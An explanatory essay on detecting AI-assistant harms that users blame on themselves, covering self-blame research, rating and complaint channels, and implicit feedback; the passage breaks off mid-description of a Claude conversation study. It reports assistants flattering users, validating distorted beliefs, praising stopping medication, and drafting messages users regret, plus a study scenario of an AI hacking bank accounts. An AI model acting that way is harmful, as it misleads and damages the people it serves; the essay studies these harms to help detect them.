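# Detecting AI harms that users blame on themselves

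## How a harm becomes a report, and how self-blame stops it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions, give advice and write text for hundreds of millions of people. Like other consumer businesses, the companies that develop them learn about many failures when unhappy users tell them. But users do this only if they think the product had something to do with the problem. Some conclude that they asked badly, trusted too much or lacked discipline, and they never complain. Self-blame here means explaining a bad outcome by one's own failings when the product contributed to it. The question is whether ratings, complaints and incident reports can detect these harms, and what a developer or an outsider checking on one can do if they can't.

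In an invented case, Anna has fallen out with an old friend who cancelled on her twice. She describes the quarrel to an assistant and asks what to say. The assistant tells her that her feelings are valid and drafts a firm message about boundaries, in a tone she would never use herself. She thinks it is well written, gives it a thumbs-up and sends it unchanged. The friend replies that it reads like a letter from a lawyer, then stops answering. A month later, Anna has accepted that the friendship is over. She thinks she should have known better, and she keeps using the assistant for recipes and work emails. The developer has a record of her thumbs-up and continued use, but no report of the harm.

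Anna's case resembles real ones. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, using a tool that summarises groups of similar chats to protect users' privacy. One group held about 50 instances of people who had sent partners, exes or relatives messages that the assistant had drafted or coached, and who then told the assistant that they regretted it. The summary mentions damaged relationships and self-blame, and one phrase from the chats is "I should have listened to my own intuition". Anger at the assistant also appeared, as in "you made me do stupid things". Fifty is a tiny fraction of 1.5 million, but the method could only detect people who said what had happened in the same conversation, so it would have missed Anna, who never went back to hers.

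Anna has a point. She sent a message in someone else's voice to a person she had known for years, and she may be right about everything she blames herself for. But harm here means damage to which the product contributed, whether or not the user also did something wrong. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) quotes the definitions behind two well-known public databases of AI incidents, and neither requires a blameless victim. The AI Incident Database requires that an AI system be "implicated" in the harm. The monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, counts events in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm.

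The product must still have contributed to the harm. If the friend would have left whatever Anna wrote, the assistant did her no harm in this sense, though a single conversation will seldom show whether that is true. But if the product did contribute, the developer still has reason to act when the user is partly at fault. Although it can't make Anna more careful, it can have the assistant ask what she wants from the friendship before drafting.

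### Naming, blaming and claiming

Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1981), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, criticised their field, the sociology of law, for studying courts and officials while neglecting injuries that never reached them. They divided the path from injury to dispute into steps. Naming is telling oneself that an experience has been harmful. Blaming is attributing the injury to the fault of another person or organisation and believing that something might be done about it. Claiming is telling the party held responsible and asking for a remedy.

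Their running example is asbestos. Shipyard workers who installed insulation took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. They named the injury when they came to see this as a problem. They moved on to blaming if they held the employer or the manufacturer responsible, and to claiming if they asked either one for compensation.

Anna has reached the naming stage, since she knows exactly what she has lost. But she holds herself responsible, which doesn't count as blaming in this scheme, so she has no grievance to put in a complaint.

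Self-blame can also act earlier. According to Felstiner and colleagues, people who blame themselves are less likely to see an experience as injurious, and less likely to voice a grievance if they do. Anna might come to think of the episode as a lesson learned, and then she wouldn't mention it even if asked directly about bad experiences.

Felstiner and colleagues took this idea from attribution theory, the branch of psychology that studies how people explain events, and did not test it themselves. A companion article, *Social Psychology and the Emergence of Disputes* (Coates and Penrod, 1981), describes a postal survey of 2,849 consumers, most of them over 65, who each recounted their worst purchase of the past few years. "Direct action" meant anything beyond grumbling to friends or not buying the product again. Self-blame was the variable most strongly associated with taking no direct action.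 Income, education and age predicted little.

The evidence is only correlational, as Coates and Penrod point out, and people may start blaming themselves after they have given up on complaining. The order hardly matters for detection, because self-blamers are missing from the complaints either way, but it matters a good deal for the remedy. An easier way to complain would bring in reports from some of these people if they gave up first, but not if they blamed themselves first.

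Felstiner and colleagues also argued that most cases drop out early, because people don't see an injury, hold nobody responsible for it, or tell only their friends. Once people have a grievance, silence is less common. Coates and Penrod cite surveys, including the household study that Miller and Sarat report in *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes*, in which 70 to 80 percent of people with a grievance usually complained or took some other corrective step (the rate for discrimination was much lower). Miller and Sarat were asking about problems serious enough for a civil court, so the share for a bad chatbot reply is probably far smaller. Felstiner and colleagues suspected that waiving court fees and opening small-claims courts would mostly help people who already had a dispute, and so widen the gap between them and everyone else. Because so many cases drop out early, a better complaint form could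 do the same, bringing in more reports from users who already complain.

### Four groups who stay silent

A developer who receives no complaint about a harm could be in any of four situations, and what works in one can be useless in another.

Harm is unrecognised when the person has not noticed the damage or does not regard it as damage. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) reports interviews with 34 adults under 30 who compared manipulative chatbot replies with neutral ones. In one scenario the chatbot praised a user for stopping their medication, and several participants thought the praise was natural. One found it "heart-warming" and felt deceived only after reading the more responsible alternative. The participants were judging scripted scenarios, not their own lives, but their reactions suggest how a harmful reply can escape notice when it is pleasant. In the Claude conversations that Sharma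 and colleagues studied, most users who had acted on distorted beliefs validated by the assistant still held those beliefs.

People who don't realize that a product harmed them will honestly say no when asked, so somebody else has to notice the harm. Felstiner and colleagues suggested inspecting the documents where possible. For example, a researcher can find house buyers with unfair loans by reading the contracts. They also imagined a population in which radiation will give 30 percent of people cancer but only 10 percent know that they are sick. The gap shows that there are unnoticed cases, but not who has them. For an AI assistant, researchers could similarly read conversations or compare groups of users. Both methods require someone to decide on users' behalf what counts as harm, which is a drawback because people disagree about what is bad for them.

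Users who blame themselves are easier to reach because they know something went wrong, so the remedy is to ask them about the event without mentioning fault. Anna would say no if the developer asked whether its product had harmed her, but she might well say yes if someone asked whether anything had gone badly after she used an assistant's advice.

It would also help Anna to learn that she isn't the only one. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) observes that a harmed person may not know whether the experience was isolated or part of a pattern, and Anna has seen only one failure, her own. Talking to other people won't necessarily correct her. When participants in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) judged scenes of an AI misbehaving, they often faulted the human as well, sometimes for poor prompting. Publicity can be more effective at revealing a pattern. Felstiner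 and colleagues recount that after a woman in Chicago described on television how she had won damages from the police over a strip search during a routine traffic citation, hundreds of women phoned the station with similar stories. For a developer, though, a burst of reports like that is evidence that a problem exists, but a very poor measure of how common it is or whether it is growing.

Some users blame neither the assistant nor themselves. One participant in the *Siren Song* interviews said "I don't know who to blame". Flattery can also lead users to blame a third person. A study in the journal *Science* tested 11 leading AI systems and found that all of them were overly agreeable to some degree, Fortune (2026) reported. People trusted and preferred the flattering answers, which also made them less inclined to apologise or take responsibility, according to Michigan Public's *Sycophantic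 AI flatters and suggests you are not to blame* (2026). Anna might therefore decide that her friend was the problem all along. The developer would hear just as little from her, so self-blame may not be the reason for most unreported harms. Asking what happened, without asking who was at fault, should still identify these users, provided they see the lost friendship as a loss.

Other users do blame the AI, so they have a grievance, but they never turn it into a claim by reporting it, often because they see no use in doing so. "There is not much the user can do," said one *Siren Song* participant, who thought the only option was to stop using the model. These are the users who would be more likely to report if the form were short, a person replied, and they saw some sign that reports change anything. A developer can also ask users about problems before they report any, like the retailer in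 Felstiner and colleagues' article who asks buyers whether they have complaints. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that little research exists on supporting voluntary reports, for example from people with limited technical knowledge.

The remaining users report the harm, but to someone other than the developer. Through a freedom-of-information request, the news site Gizmodo obtained a year of complaints about ChatGPT, 93 in total, from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection regulator. Many were about ordinary problems with subscriptions and scams, but one person reported a sick dog after following advice on feeding a puppy, and another reported burned skin after following instructions for cleaning a washing machine. Some people go to a regulator because the company has already failed to help them. In FedScoop's *Responsive Complaints* (2025), a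 set of FTC complaints about OpenAI, a customer in Taiwan writes that instructions from ChatGPT wiped several storage drives and that OpenAI's support service denied responsibility. Others talk to people who have had similar experiences. A team including Nick Haber and Desmond Ong (2026) analysed the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of whom it found through a support group.

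Information about these harms already exists, so the remedy is to collect it from regulators, support groups, forums, and doctors or therapists who hear about it from patients. The FTC received 93 complaints in a year about a product with hundreds of millions of users. That count doesn't measure how much harm there is, but it suggests that few people think of the FTC when a chatbot gives them bad advice.

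### What the developer can see

A developer usually has a few channels for hearing from users. Ratings, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, apply to a single reply, and users can give them before they know how things turned out, as Anna did. Support tickets come mostly from people who want something back, like a refund or a lost account. To fill in an incident form, a user has to describe a harm and the product's part in it, which requires having already blamed the product. All of these are explicit feedback, which means a rating, complaint or bug report that a user chooses to send.

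Conversation logs, by contrast, don't depend on users deciding to report a harm. A developer can search them for implicit feedback, meaning signs of satisfaction or trouble in what users write or do without rating anything. Examples include a user rewriting the same request four times or coming back to say that the message was a disaster. But logs don't record what happens after the conversation ends.

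Waiting for users to submit tickets and forms is called spontaneous reporting, the method national drug-safety schemes use. Searching logs or questioning a sample of users can be active surveillance, which means looking for harm in a defined population whether or not anyone has reported it. The table shows what each channel would probably contain if Anna's story had gone each of the four ways.

| The user | Ratings | Tickets and incident forms | Conversation logs |
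|---|---|---|---|
| notices nothing | a thumbs-up, or none | nothing | the advice, with no sign of regret |
| blames herself | a thumbs-up from before the message was sent | nothing | regret, if she returns to the chat |
| blames the AI but doesn't report it | perhaps a late thumbs-down | nothing | perhaps an angry remark, or she stops using it |
| tells someone else | perhaps a thumbs-down | nothing, or a ticket that went badly | the advice, which nobody connects to the outside complaint |

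Public incident databases do little to fill the gaps. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass through to enter one, and the second is that somebody recognises the harm as an AI failure. Self-blame stops a case at that filter. The databases also depend much more on journalists than on users. Of the 5,866 submissions that the AI Incident Database had received when Mengesha and colleagues counted, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, and most submissions were news articles. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, found that a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform mediated every case and that no child's own account appeared. It also warns that slow harms such as growing dependency rarely produce a distinct event to report. Anna's lost friendship did produce one when the message went out, but only Anna and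 the friend, who no longer speaks to her, know about it.

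## Judging which harms users will blame on themselves

A developer with millions of users can't investigate every conversation, so it helps to predict where self-blame is likely. The best evidence comes from outside AI, much of it from mental health care. Treatment resembles using an AI assistant in that the result depends partly on what the provider supplies and partly on what the person does with it. When nothing improves, the person can blame the provider or themselves.

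### Patients who blame themselves when treatment fails

*The self-directed patient in guided internet-delivered CBT* (Standal, Kenter and colleagues, 2026) examines an online version of cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change habits of thought and behaviour. Norwegian mental health services offer this online version for depression, panic disorder and social anxiety. Patients work through eight or nine modules by themselves in up to 14 weeks, while a therapist answers their written messages, typically within three working days. After the treatment, four clinics asked patients to describe its most positive and most negative outcome, and the researchers analysed free-text answers from 296 people.

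When asked about negative outcomes, some of these patients criticised themselves and blamed their trouble with the programme on procrastination or poor discipline, though nobody had asked who was at fault. One wrote that the programme gave "a bit too much freedom", which "with my messy brain" meant leaving things unfinished, and this annoyed them. This patient had noticed a weakness in the programme's design but still took the blame for it.

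The staff may have encouraged this. The researchers interviewed 31 staff members, who described the ideal patient as motivated and self-driven. One manager thought that making the patient responsible was very important for the treatment's success. But the study can't show that patients absorbed this view from staff, because the researchers could not link individual patients to the people who treated them. Depression itself also brings guilt and self-criticism, and almost half of the patients were in the depression programme. Other patients faulted the format and asked for clearer deadlines and more contact with a therapist.

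Standal and colleagues write that patients "frequently" framed their difficulties as personal failure, but short comments on a routine survey are a poor basis for estimating a percentage. The comments also came from the more persistent patients, who had completed 5.6 modules on average, compared with 3.1 for those who left the questions blank. People who gave up early may have blamed themselves more, or may have decided that the programme was useless.

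Online therapy demands a lot of effort, so someone might feel they hadn't made enough. But people can also blame themselves when a tablet doesn't work, even though taking one requires very little effort. Di Leone, Fransson and colleagues (2026), in *It seems like they are guessing*, interviewed ten Swedish outpatients with personality disorders about their psychiatric medication. Clinical guidelines generally discourage using drugs for the core symptoms of these disorders, and the evidence that drugs help is uncertain, so it should be no surprise when one does nothing. Yet one patient said of medication not working, "when someone says it should, I think there's something wrong with me". Another remembered follow-up appointments where the message seemed to be that she was an impossible case.

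None of the ten spontaneously recalled a clinician telling them clearly what the guidelines recommend. They were trying to explain a failure without the information that would have made it seem ordinary. But the group is tiny, and six of the ten came from a clinic where one of the researchers was a manager. Most had a diagnosis that often involves an unstable sense of self, so they may doubt themselves more readily than most people.

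*How Does Therapy Harm?* (Curran, Parry and colleagues, 2019) drew on a wider range of patients, combining 32 qualitative studies with 27 first-person testimonies from blogs, books and websites. Its list of adverse effects includes self-blame, guilt, shame and self-doubt. The researchers deliberately picked the most detailed accounts of harm, so the list doesn't show how often these effects occur. Some of the testimonies describe how self-blame can end. One former client wrote that making a complaint "helped me put the blame where it belongs". Another stopped feeling isolated and different after finding other victims. Felstiner and colleagues placed blaming before claiming, but for the client who complained, writing the complaint was part of working out who was to blame. Asking what happened, without mentioning fault, may therefore also reach people who would never start with an accusation.

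Patients who blame themselves can also be partly right. For *Patient perspectives on non-response to psychotherapy for borderline personality disorder*, Woodbridge, Townsend and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 people in Australia, 12 of whom felt they were now responding well to treatment. The interviewer first told them that up to half of patients don't respond well, then asked them why. Even so, the interviewees named patients' own shortcomings, such as denial and an unwillingness to take responsibility or work hard. They also named long waiting lists, unaffordable fees, chaotic homes and therapists with whom they didn't feel safe, and all of these explanations could be true at once.

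### Subpostmasters and the Horizon accounting system

The British Post Office scandal shows how much people can doubt themselves when an organisation insists that its software is sound. From 1999, the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters run most of these branches. Errors in Horizon made it look as if money had gone missing. The subpostmasters' contract made them responsible for losses caused by their own carelessness or mistakes, and the Post Office routinely demanded that they repay what Horizon recorded as missing. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon data.

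In 2022 former subpostmasters began telling a public inquiry how they had reacted to the shortfalls. Many had gone over their receipts again and again, made up the difference from savings, and wondered whether they were incompetent. Some had suspected their staff or their relatives. When they called the Post Office for help, it told many of them that nobody else was having this problem.

A subpostmaster who really was the only one with a shortfall would have had reason to suspect the way they ran the till, because a fault in software that thousands of branches use ought to appear in many of them. Subpostmasters who blamed themselves were therefore reasoning sensibly from false information. In the first volume of the inquiry's final report, published in July 2025, Williams found that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors.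 The Post Office nevertheless maintained that Horizon's data was always accurate.

Alan Bates, who ran a branch in north Wales, blamed Horizon rather than himself early on. He refused to repay the shortfalls, and the Post Office ended his contract in 2003. Others stopped blaming themselves when they learned that other subpostmasters had the same problem. In 2009 the magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters, and later that year Bates and others formed a campaign group. A group of 555 claimants eventually took the Post Office to the High Court, where a judge found in 2019 that bugs in Horizon had created false shortfalls.

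The witnesses were recalling events from many years before, and they spoke after the courts had vindicated them, which could have affected their memories. They had also faced ruin and prison, which few chatbot users do. But AI users are isolated by default, as the witnesses were. Conversations with an assistant are private, and two people who ask for the same thing can get different answers, so neither can easily check whether a bad reply was typical, and each may assume they are the only one without being told so.

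The subpostmasters did phone for help, and the Post Office could have treated those calls as reports of a fault. People who doubt their own competence may well contact support, but they will ask what they are doing wrong, and whoever answers may record the case as a user's mistake. Developers looking for these harms should therefore check tickets closed as "user error."

### Users who fault their own voice or prompts

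Few studies have looked directly at whether people blame themselves when an AI system fails them. The clearest evidence concerns speech recognition, which is used in voice assistants and phone systems. In *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) surveyed 215 Americans in Atlanta, Miami Beach and Tucson and on the Gulf Coast. All regularly used voice technology and described themselves as speakers of dialects that such systems tend to handle badly. They answered multiple-choice questions and described their experiences and feelings in their own words.

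Many participants took the failures personally. "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language," said one in Atlanta. A Navajo speaker in Tucson described always asking "what am I doing wrong" and never thinking that the device might need fixing. The same person also said that the technology was not made for people like them, and that the failure is "really not your fault". Evidently, people can know that a product is at fault and still blame themselves. If this holds for chatbots, a line under the text box warning that AI can make mistakes will do little to prevent self-blame.

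Another participant in Tucson asked, "why am I the only one struggling with this". The idea came from noticing that most people don't have trouble with the technology, not from a helpline. The comparison was misleading because the people around this participant spoke differently than they did.

Liang and Wassink did not ask participants to choose between blaming themselves and blaming the product, so the study doesn't measure how often they blamed themselves. The closest measure is that 27 percent reported feeling self-conscious about their speech, ranging from 17 percent in Atlanta to 44 percent in Tucson. Adapting to the machine was far more common. About 83 percent repeated themselves when the system failed, and at the three sites that offered the option, 71 percent slowed their speech. Half said they had responded to failures by no longer using the technology. The researchers recruited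 through community centres, universities, a conference and word of mouth, so these percentages describe the participants and not speakers of their dialects in general.

Users may blame themselves partly because a harm is ambiguous. Liang and Wassink draw on research by Bhattacharyya and Berdahl about women of colour at work. When colleagues overlooked them, which could have several explanations, the women tended to feel shame and blame themselves. When colleagues mistook them for someone else, which is harder to misread, they tended to get angry. A misheard word on a phone is similarly ambiguous, because the speaker might have mumbled.

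Other people can also blame users when an AI fails. In *Designing for Harm Reduction* (2024), a study of multicultural users' experiences with voice assistants, several participants recalled that others had blamed them for the assistant's mistakes, such as meetings that Google Assistant had entered incorrectly in one man's calendar. Participants had also learned to expect little. One thought that assistants should understand accents "to some extent, not to 100 percent". People who expect so little may see nothing to complain about, whoever they think is at fault.

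Some users do blame the machine. In *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures* (2023), one participant had never managed to get an assistant to play a particular song in another language, and concluded that it "just has no ability to understand me in a different language". This participant could compare results across languages. If an assistant handles requests in English but fails with every request in Spanish or French, the language is a more obvious explanation than the speaker.

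Programming students also found fault with the tool more often than with themselves. In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024), beginners described a task in plain English to a model that writes code, and were then asked what was hard about it. About 26 percent mentioned bugs in the generated code or trouble fixing them, and 8 percent were frustrated by the model's randomness, while 10 percent had difficulty understanding the problem and 8 percent the code. Reporting a difficulty is a little different from assigning blame. Students can also see at once that a program is broken when they run it, whereas Anna had to wait for her friend's reply and still couldn't be sure what had caused it.

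Skill matters with these tools. *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examined whether beginners fail because they lack the technical vocabulary or because they don't realise how much information the model needs. The information in a prompt predicted success, while poor vocabulary was only correlated with failure. Students also got stuck making trivial edits. So a student who blames a bad prompt may be right, but she may be wrong to blame her failure on not knowing the jargon.

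There is even less evidence about personal advice. The closest match to Anna's case is still the small group of regretted messages in the Claude conversations. Speech recognition therefore provides the best reason to believe that AI users blame themselves, but it differs from a chatbot because a voice is close to a person's identity in a way that a prompt usually isn't.

### Whom people blame in someone else's case

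Experiments on blame usually ask participants to judge a stranger, and the results seem at first to suggest that self-blame is rare. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), 50 people read a story about a user who tells an AI system to make money, which it does by hacking into bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave the AI an average of 78 for blame and the user 45.

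The result depends heavily on who decides what. In a second study, when the user ordered the hacking, participants gave the user a score of 87 and the AI 47. Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles. When an AI told a person to make money by hacking and the person did it, participants gave the person about 87 and the AI 57. When the AI asked only for money and the person came up with the hacking, the person received 94 and the AI 25.

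This reversal is the version most like an advice chatbot, because the assistant suggests something and a person carries it out. Anna committed no crime, and a draft message is much milder than an order to rob a bank. Still, the study gives little reason to think observers would side with her against the assistant.

Mentioning the developer can reduce how much people blame the user. In a fourth study, Carro and Lagnado added a developer to the story. In the version where the AI chose the hacking, the developer had also skipped its security tests. Participants blamed the user significantly less than in the version without a developer, while their view of the AI hardly changed. People thinking about a bad experience with a chatbot may not have its developer in mind. An interviewer who names the developer could shift some of the blame, which is a reason to ask what happened first.

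Mock jurors were less generous to users and victims. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 199 Americans each judge two of four cases, about a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. Just over a third assigned the AI some fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

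Three participants started with the same figures for the manuscript case: 10 percent for the victim, 40 for the company, 35 for the user and 15 for the AI. One moved the AI's whole share to the company, raising the company's share to 55 percent. Another lowered the company's share to 30 percent and finished with 25 for the victim, 45 for the user and none for the AI.

In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI (73 percent), some of its share of the blame moved to the victim or the user. That number overstates the shift, because removing the AI raises everyone else's percentage even if the juror still blames them in the same proportions. After allowing for this, Nguyen and colleagues found that fault shifted towards the victim or user in a sizeable minority of verdicts, 26 of 95 (27 percent).

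A user who thinks of an assistant as just a tool is much like a juror in the second round. If the tool can't be at fault, somebody else must be, and the obvious candidate is the person who typed the prompt. Many people think this way. When the interviewer for *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* asked how AI can be bad, 17 of the 28 participants brought up the ways humans use it, and one said, "That's a people problem".

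Such views may also be hard to change with general information. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 815 Americans to rank the user, the developer and the AI system by their responsibility for various harms, before and after reading about AI. Whether the articles described AI in human terms made little difference. One group of 97 instead read warnings about catastrophic risks and came away with a more negative view of AI's effect on society, but held users about as responsible as before.

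### Why people may judge their own case differently

Carro and Lagnado spelled out what each party in their experiment's stories had contributed, so that participants wouldn't have to guess. Anna has to guess whether her friend left because of the message, because of the earlier quarrel, or for reasons unrelated to her. Her evidence is mostly about her own choices, because she can remember the moment when she could have rewritten the draft but has never seen the better draft that the assistant might have produced.

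Distance may also affect how people judge harms. *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* cites research by Eyal and colleagues in which people judged moral violations more severely, and considered the circumstances less, when the violations were remote in time or relevance. A reader may therefore condemn a chatbot in a story for behavior they would excuse in their own life, particularly if the chatbot had recently been useful to them.

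Psychologists, however, have repeatedly found a self-serving bias, a tendency to take credit for successes and blame outside causes for failures. This suggests that Anna should be quicker than an onlooker to fault the assistant. But the bias is an average, and it is weaker among people with depression, who may also be more vulnerable to bad advice. The bias makes self-blame less plausible as a general rule, and it makes it more important to identify the conditions under which people do blame themselves.

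Researchers could settle part of this with an experiment in which some participants do a harmless task with an assistant that quietly gives them poor help, others see an exact record of what happened, and both groups are asked what went wrong. Without such results, the percentages from stories and mock trials are not a sound basis for estimating how many real users blame themselves.

### A checklist for finding likely self-blame

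A developer can go through the main uses of its product and note which of the six features below apply to each. The more features apply, the less a lack of complaints should reassure the developer. Few apply to a coding tool whose mistakes stop a program from running, although its results do depend on the prompt. All six can apply to advice about relationships, health or money. The list helps a developer decide where to look first, but it can't be converted into a rate.

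"Supported" here means that people who experienced a failure described the feature's effect in interviews, surveys or testimony. This support is modest because none of these studies varied the feature to see whether self-blame changed. "Inferred" means the link is a reasonable guess from indirect evidence.

| Feature | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The provider presents success as a matter of the user's skill or effort | Supported | Therapy patients in Standal and colleagues; the subpostmasters' liability for their own mistakes |
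| Users can't see other people's cases | Supported | Subpostmasters who heard that nobody else had the problem; a Tucson speaker in Liang and Wassink |
| Someone with authority vouches for the product | Supported | The Post Office's assurances about Horizon; patients in Di Leone and colleagues |
| The outcome is shameful | Partly supported | Shame and self-blame appear together in Curran and colleagues; that shame comes first is inferred |
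| The user acted on the advice | Inferred | Observers in Carro and Lagnado mostly blamed the person who carried out an AI's order |
| The damage comes later | Inferred | Programming students, who could see errors at once, more often faulted the code |

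## Reading thumbs ratings and complaints

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records what someone thought of a reply when they pressed the button. Anna was right that her draft was well written, and her thumbs-up became misleading only when her friend answered. She might not have been able to correct it then. In the version of ChatGPT that Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) examined in *Constraining Participation*, users couldn't change a rating after submitting it.

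A thumbs-down also doesn't show whether the assistant got a date wrong, wrote too much or refused to help. Products often offer a text box after the click, but fewer people fill it in. Of the 526 ChatGPT users whom Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed in May 2023, 76 percent had rated a reply at some point and 29 percent had written a comment. Both shares are probably far higher than among users in general, because the researchers sought out people who had given feedback.

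### Who presses the button

Most people never rate a chat assistant's replies. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined nine weeks of logs from an assistant that Google's programmers use inside their coding software. The 372 regular users in the sample had about 6,300 conversations, with some 36,000 messages to the assistant. They rated about 200 of its replies, or 0.6 percent, and those ratings came from 2 percent of the conversations.

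Feedback rates for consumer products are also low. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an estimate that 1 to 3 percent of users give thumbs feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1 percent of messages on Meta's chatbot get a heart, which users can choose by holding a finger on a reply. These percentages have different denominators (users, replies, conversations), so a developer's rate is directly comparable only with those that share its denominator.

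A low rating rate matters because the people who rate aren't a random sample of users. If they were, even one rating per thousand messages would be enough for a precise average, given hundreds of millions of users. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, people who used ChatGPT daily were more likely to rate replies, and people who had used other AI tools before it were more likely to write comments, though both associations were weak. Among the 78 respondents who had never used the feedback features, the most common reason was not knowing the option existed.

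The survey also asked commenters why they wrote. They mostly wanted to contribute to AI development, comment on their own use of the product, report a bug or suggest a feature. Social or ethical concerns about ChatGPT's answers came last among the listed motives. These were early adopters answering six months after ChatGPT's launch, and today's users may differ. Still, they seem to have used the comment box for quality control, and someone who has lost a friend is unlikely to see that as a product defect.

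Ratings are therefore missing not at random, meaning that whether a user leaves one depends on the experience it is supposed to measure. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) argues that people rate when something delights them or, far more often, when something breaks. It cites one deployed system where the raw ratings implied that 34 percent of replies were good, while the corrected estimate was 83 percent. Raw ratings probably understate quality when the failure is broken code, but they can overstate it for personal advice, because the users who came off worst may have left a thumbs-up or no rating. Reweighting the ratings to match the true mix of conversations helps only if, within each type of conversation, users who don't rate had similar experiences to those who do.

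In Meta's data, Han and colleagues found that hearts cluster in recommendations, personal writing and conversations where people bond with the AI, and that users often give a heart to end a chat on a warm note. Anna's request was for personal writing. The end of a chat is also a bad time to judge advice about a quarrel, because the user hasn't yet seen how the other person responds.

Han and colleagues checked whether hearts reflect satisfaction by looking at who kept using the chatbot. When the share of hearts in a user's first-day feedback was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 percent higher. The same increase in the share of thumbs-down went with 7 percent lower odds. This check is sensible for users who blame the product, because they tend to leave, but it doesn't help with users who blame themselves. Anna gave a thumbs-up and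 stayed, so in an analysis like this she would count as evidence that ratings work.

### Feedback that users don't know they are giving

Users reveal much more in their next message than in thumbs ratings. Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the sentiment of each programmer's message, assuming that a message like "this doesn't work" evaluates the previous reply. They skipped the first message in every conversation because it has no previous reply. They also had to separate out pasted error logs, which the model repeatedly misclassified as anger. About 7 percent of messages were classified as negative and 1 percent as positive, so this method yielded feedback more than 13 times as often as the thumbs buttons did.

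The model was reasonably accurate. When two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, the model's labels matched theirs 75 percent of the time. Programmers whose messages were more negative in the first four weeks were slightly less likely to use the tool in the next four, with a correlation of 0.15.

Everyday conversations are harder to interpret than programmers' complaints. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) hand-labelled about a hundred conversations from two public collections. They counted a message as negative feedback if the user rephrased a request, asked for something the reply had left out, or pointed out a mistake. By this broad definition, more than half of the messages late in a conversation contained feedback, most of it negative. They then used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to look for the same feedback. It found 36 percent of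 it, and 39 percent of the messages it flagged weren't feedback. Newer models would probably do better.

The measured amount of feedback depends heavily on how feedback is defined and detected. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset in which under 4 percent of about a million ChatGPT conversations contained any feedback, much of it as vague as "wrong" or "The flow is not natural". A figure such as "negative feedback in 4 percent of conversations" means little unless the developer also explains what it counted and how much its detector misses.

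Praise is especially easy to misread. Liu and colleagues found that requests that led users to praise the reply were slightly more toxic than average. In some of the examples they looked at, users thanked the model for going along with something it should have refused. The praise in these cases meant that users had got what they asked for, as Anna had.

Researchers disagree about how noisy this feedback is. Liu and colleagues tried to improve models by using the content of negative feedback, which helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the evaluation is partly at fault. In their experiments, a model that saw the user's feedback fixed the problem significantly more often than one that didn't, but the language models judging the answers often missed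 the fix and preferred the worse answer.

That dispute is about whether feedback helps to improve a reply. Feedback has clearer limits as a way to detect harm. Nam and colleagues point out that sentiment reflects what the user perceives, so a programmer can be happy with code that is subtly wrong.

Implicit feedback can help find self-blame because it doesn't depend on whom the user holds responsible. Someone who types "sorry, I explained that badly" and tries again has taken the blame, but under Liu and colleagues' definition the second attempt still counts as negative feedback on the first reply. A developer could collect such apologies and check whether the original requests were actually unclear. This only works for failures that show up during the conversation, and Anna was satisfied until well after her conversation had ended.

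### Harm in 1.5 million Claude conversations

Anyone looking for a case like Anna's in the logs has to judge the content of the conversation, not just the user's mood. Sharma and colleagues did this in *Who's in Charge?*, the study that found the group of regretted messages. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, which develops Claude, at the time. The study measured disempowerment potential, which is the risk that an assistant distorts a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, as judged from the conversation. For example, an assistant might agree that a user's neighbours are spying on them, call a user's husband toxic, or write every message a user sends to someone they are dating.

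Whether any of this harms the user depends on what they really value, which is seldom clear from a transcript. So the researchers used a separate category, "actualized" disempowerment, for conversations with signs that a distortion had actually occurred. For beliefs, the sign was that the user had adopted a false idea and acted on it, and for actions, it was usually that the user expressed regret.

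The 1.5 million conversations came from a single week in December 2025, and the analysis had four stages:

1. A small, cheap model discarded conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. About 110,000 were left, or 7 percent.
2. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for the three kinds of distortion. It also rated four warning signs: whether the user was vulnerable, was emotionally attached to the assistant, depended on it, or treated it as an authority. If the potential for distortion was moderate or severe, the model looked for signs that it had been actualized.
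3. The same model wrote short descriptions of what the user and the assistant had done.
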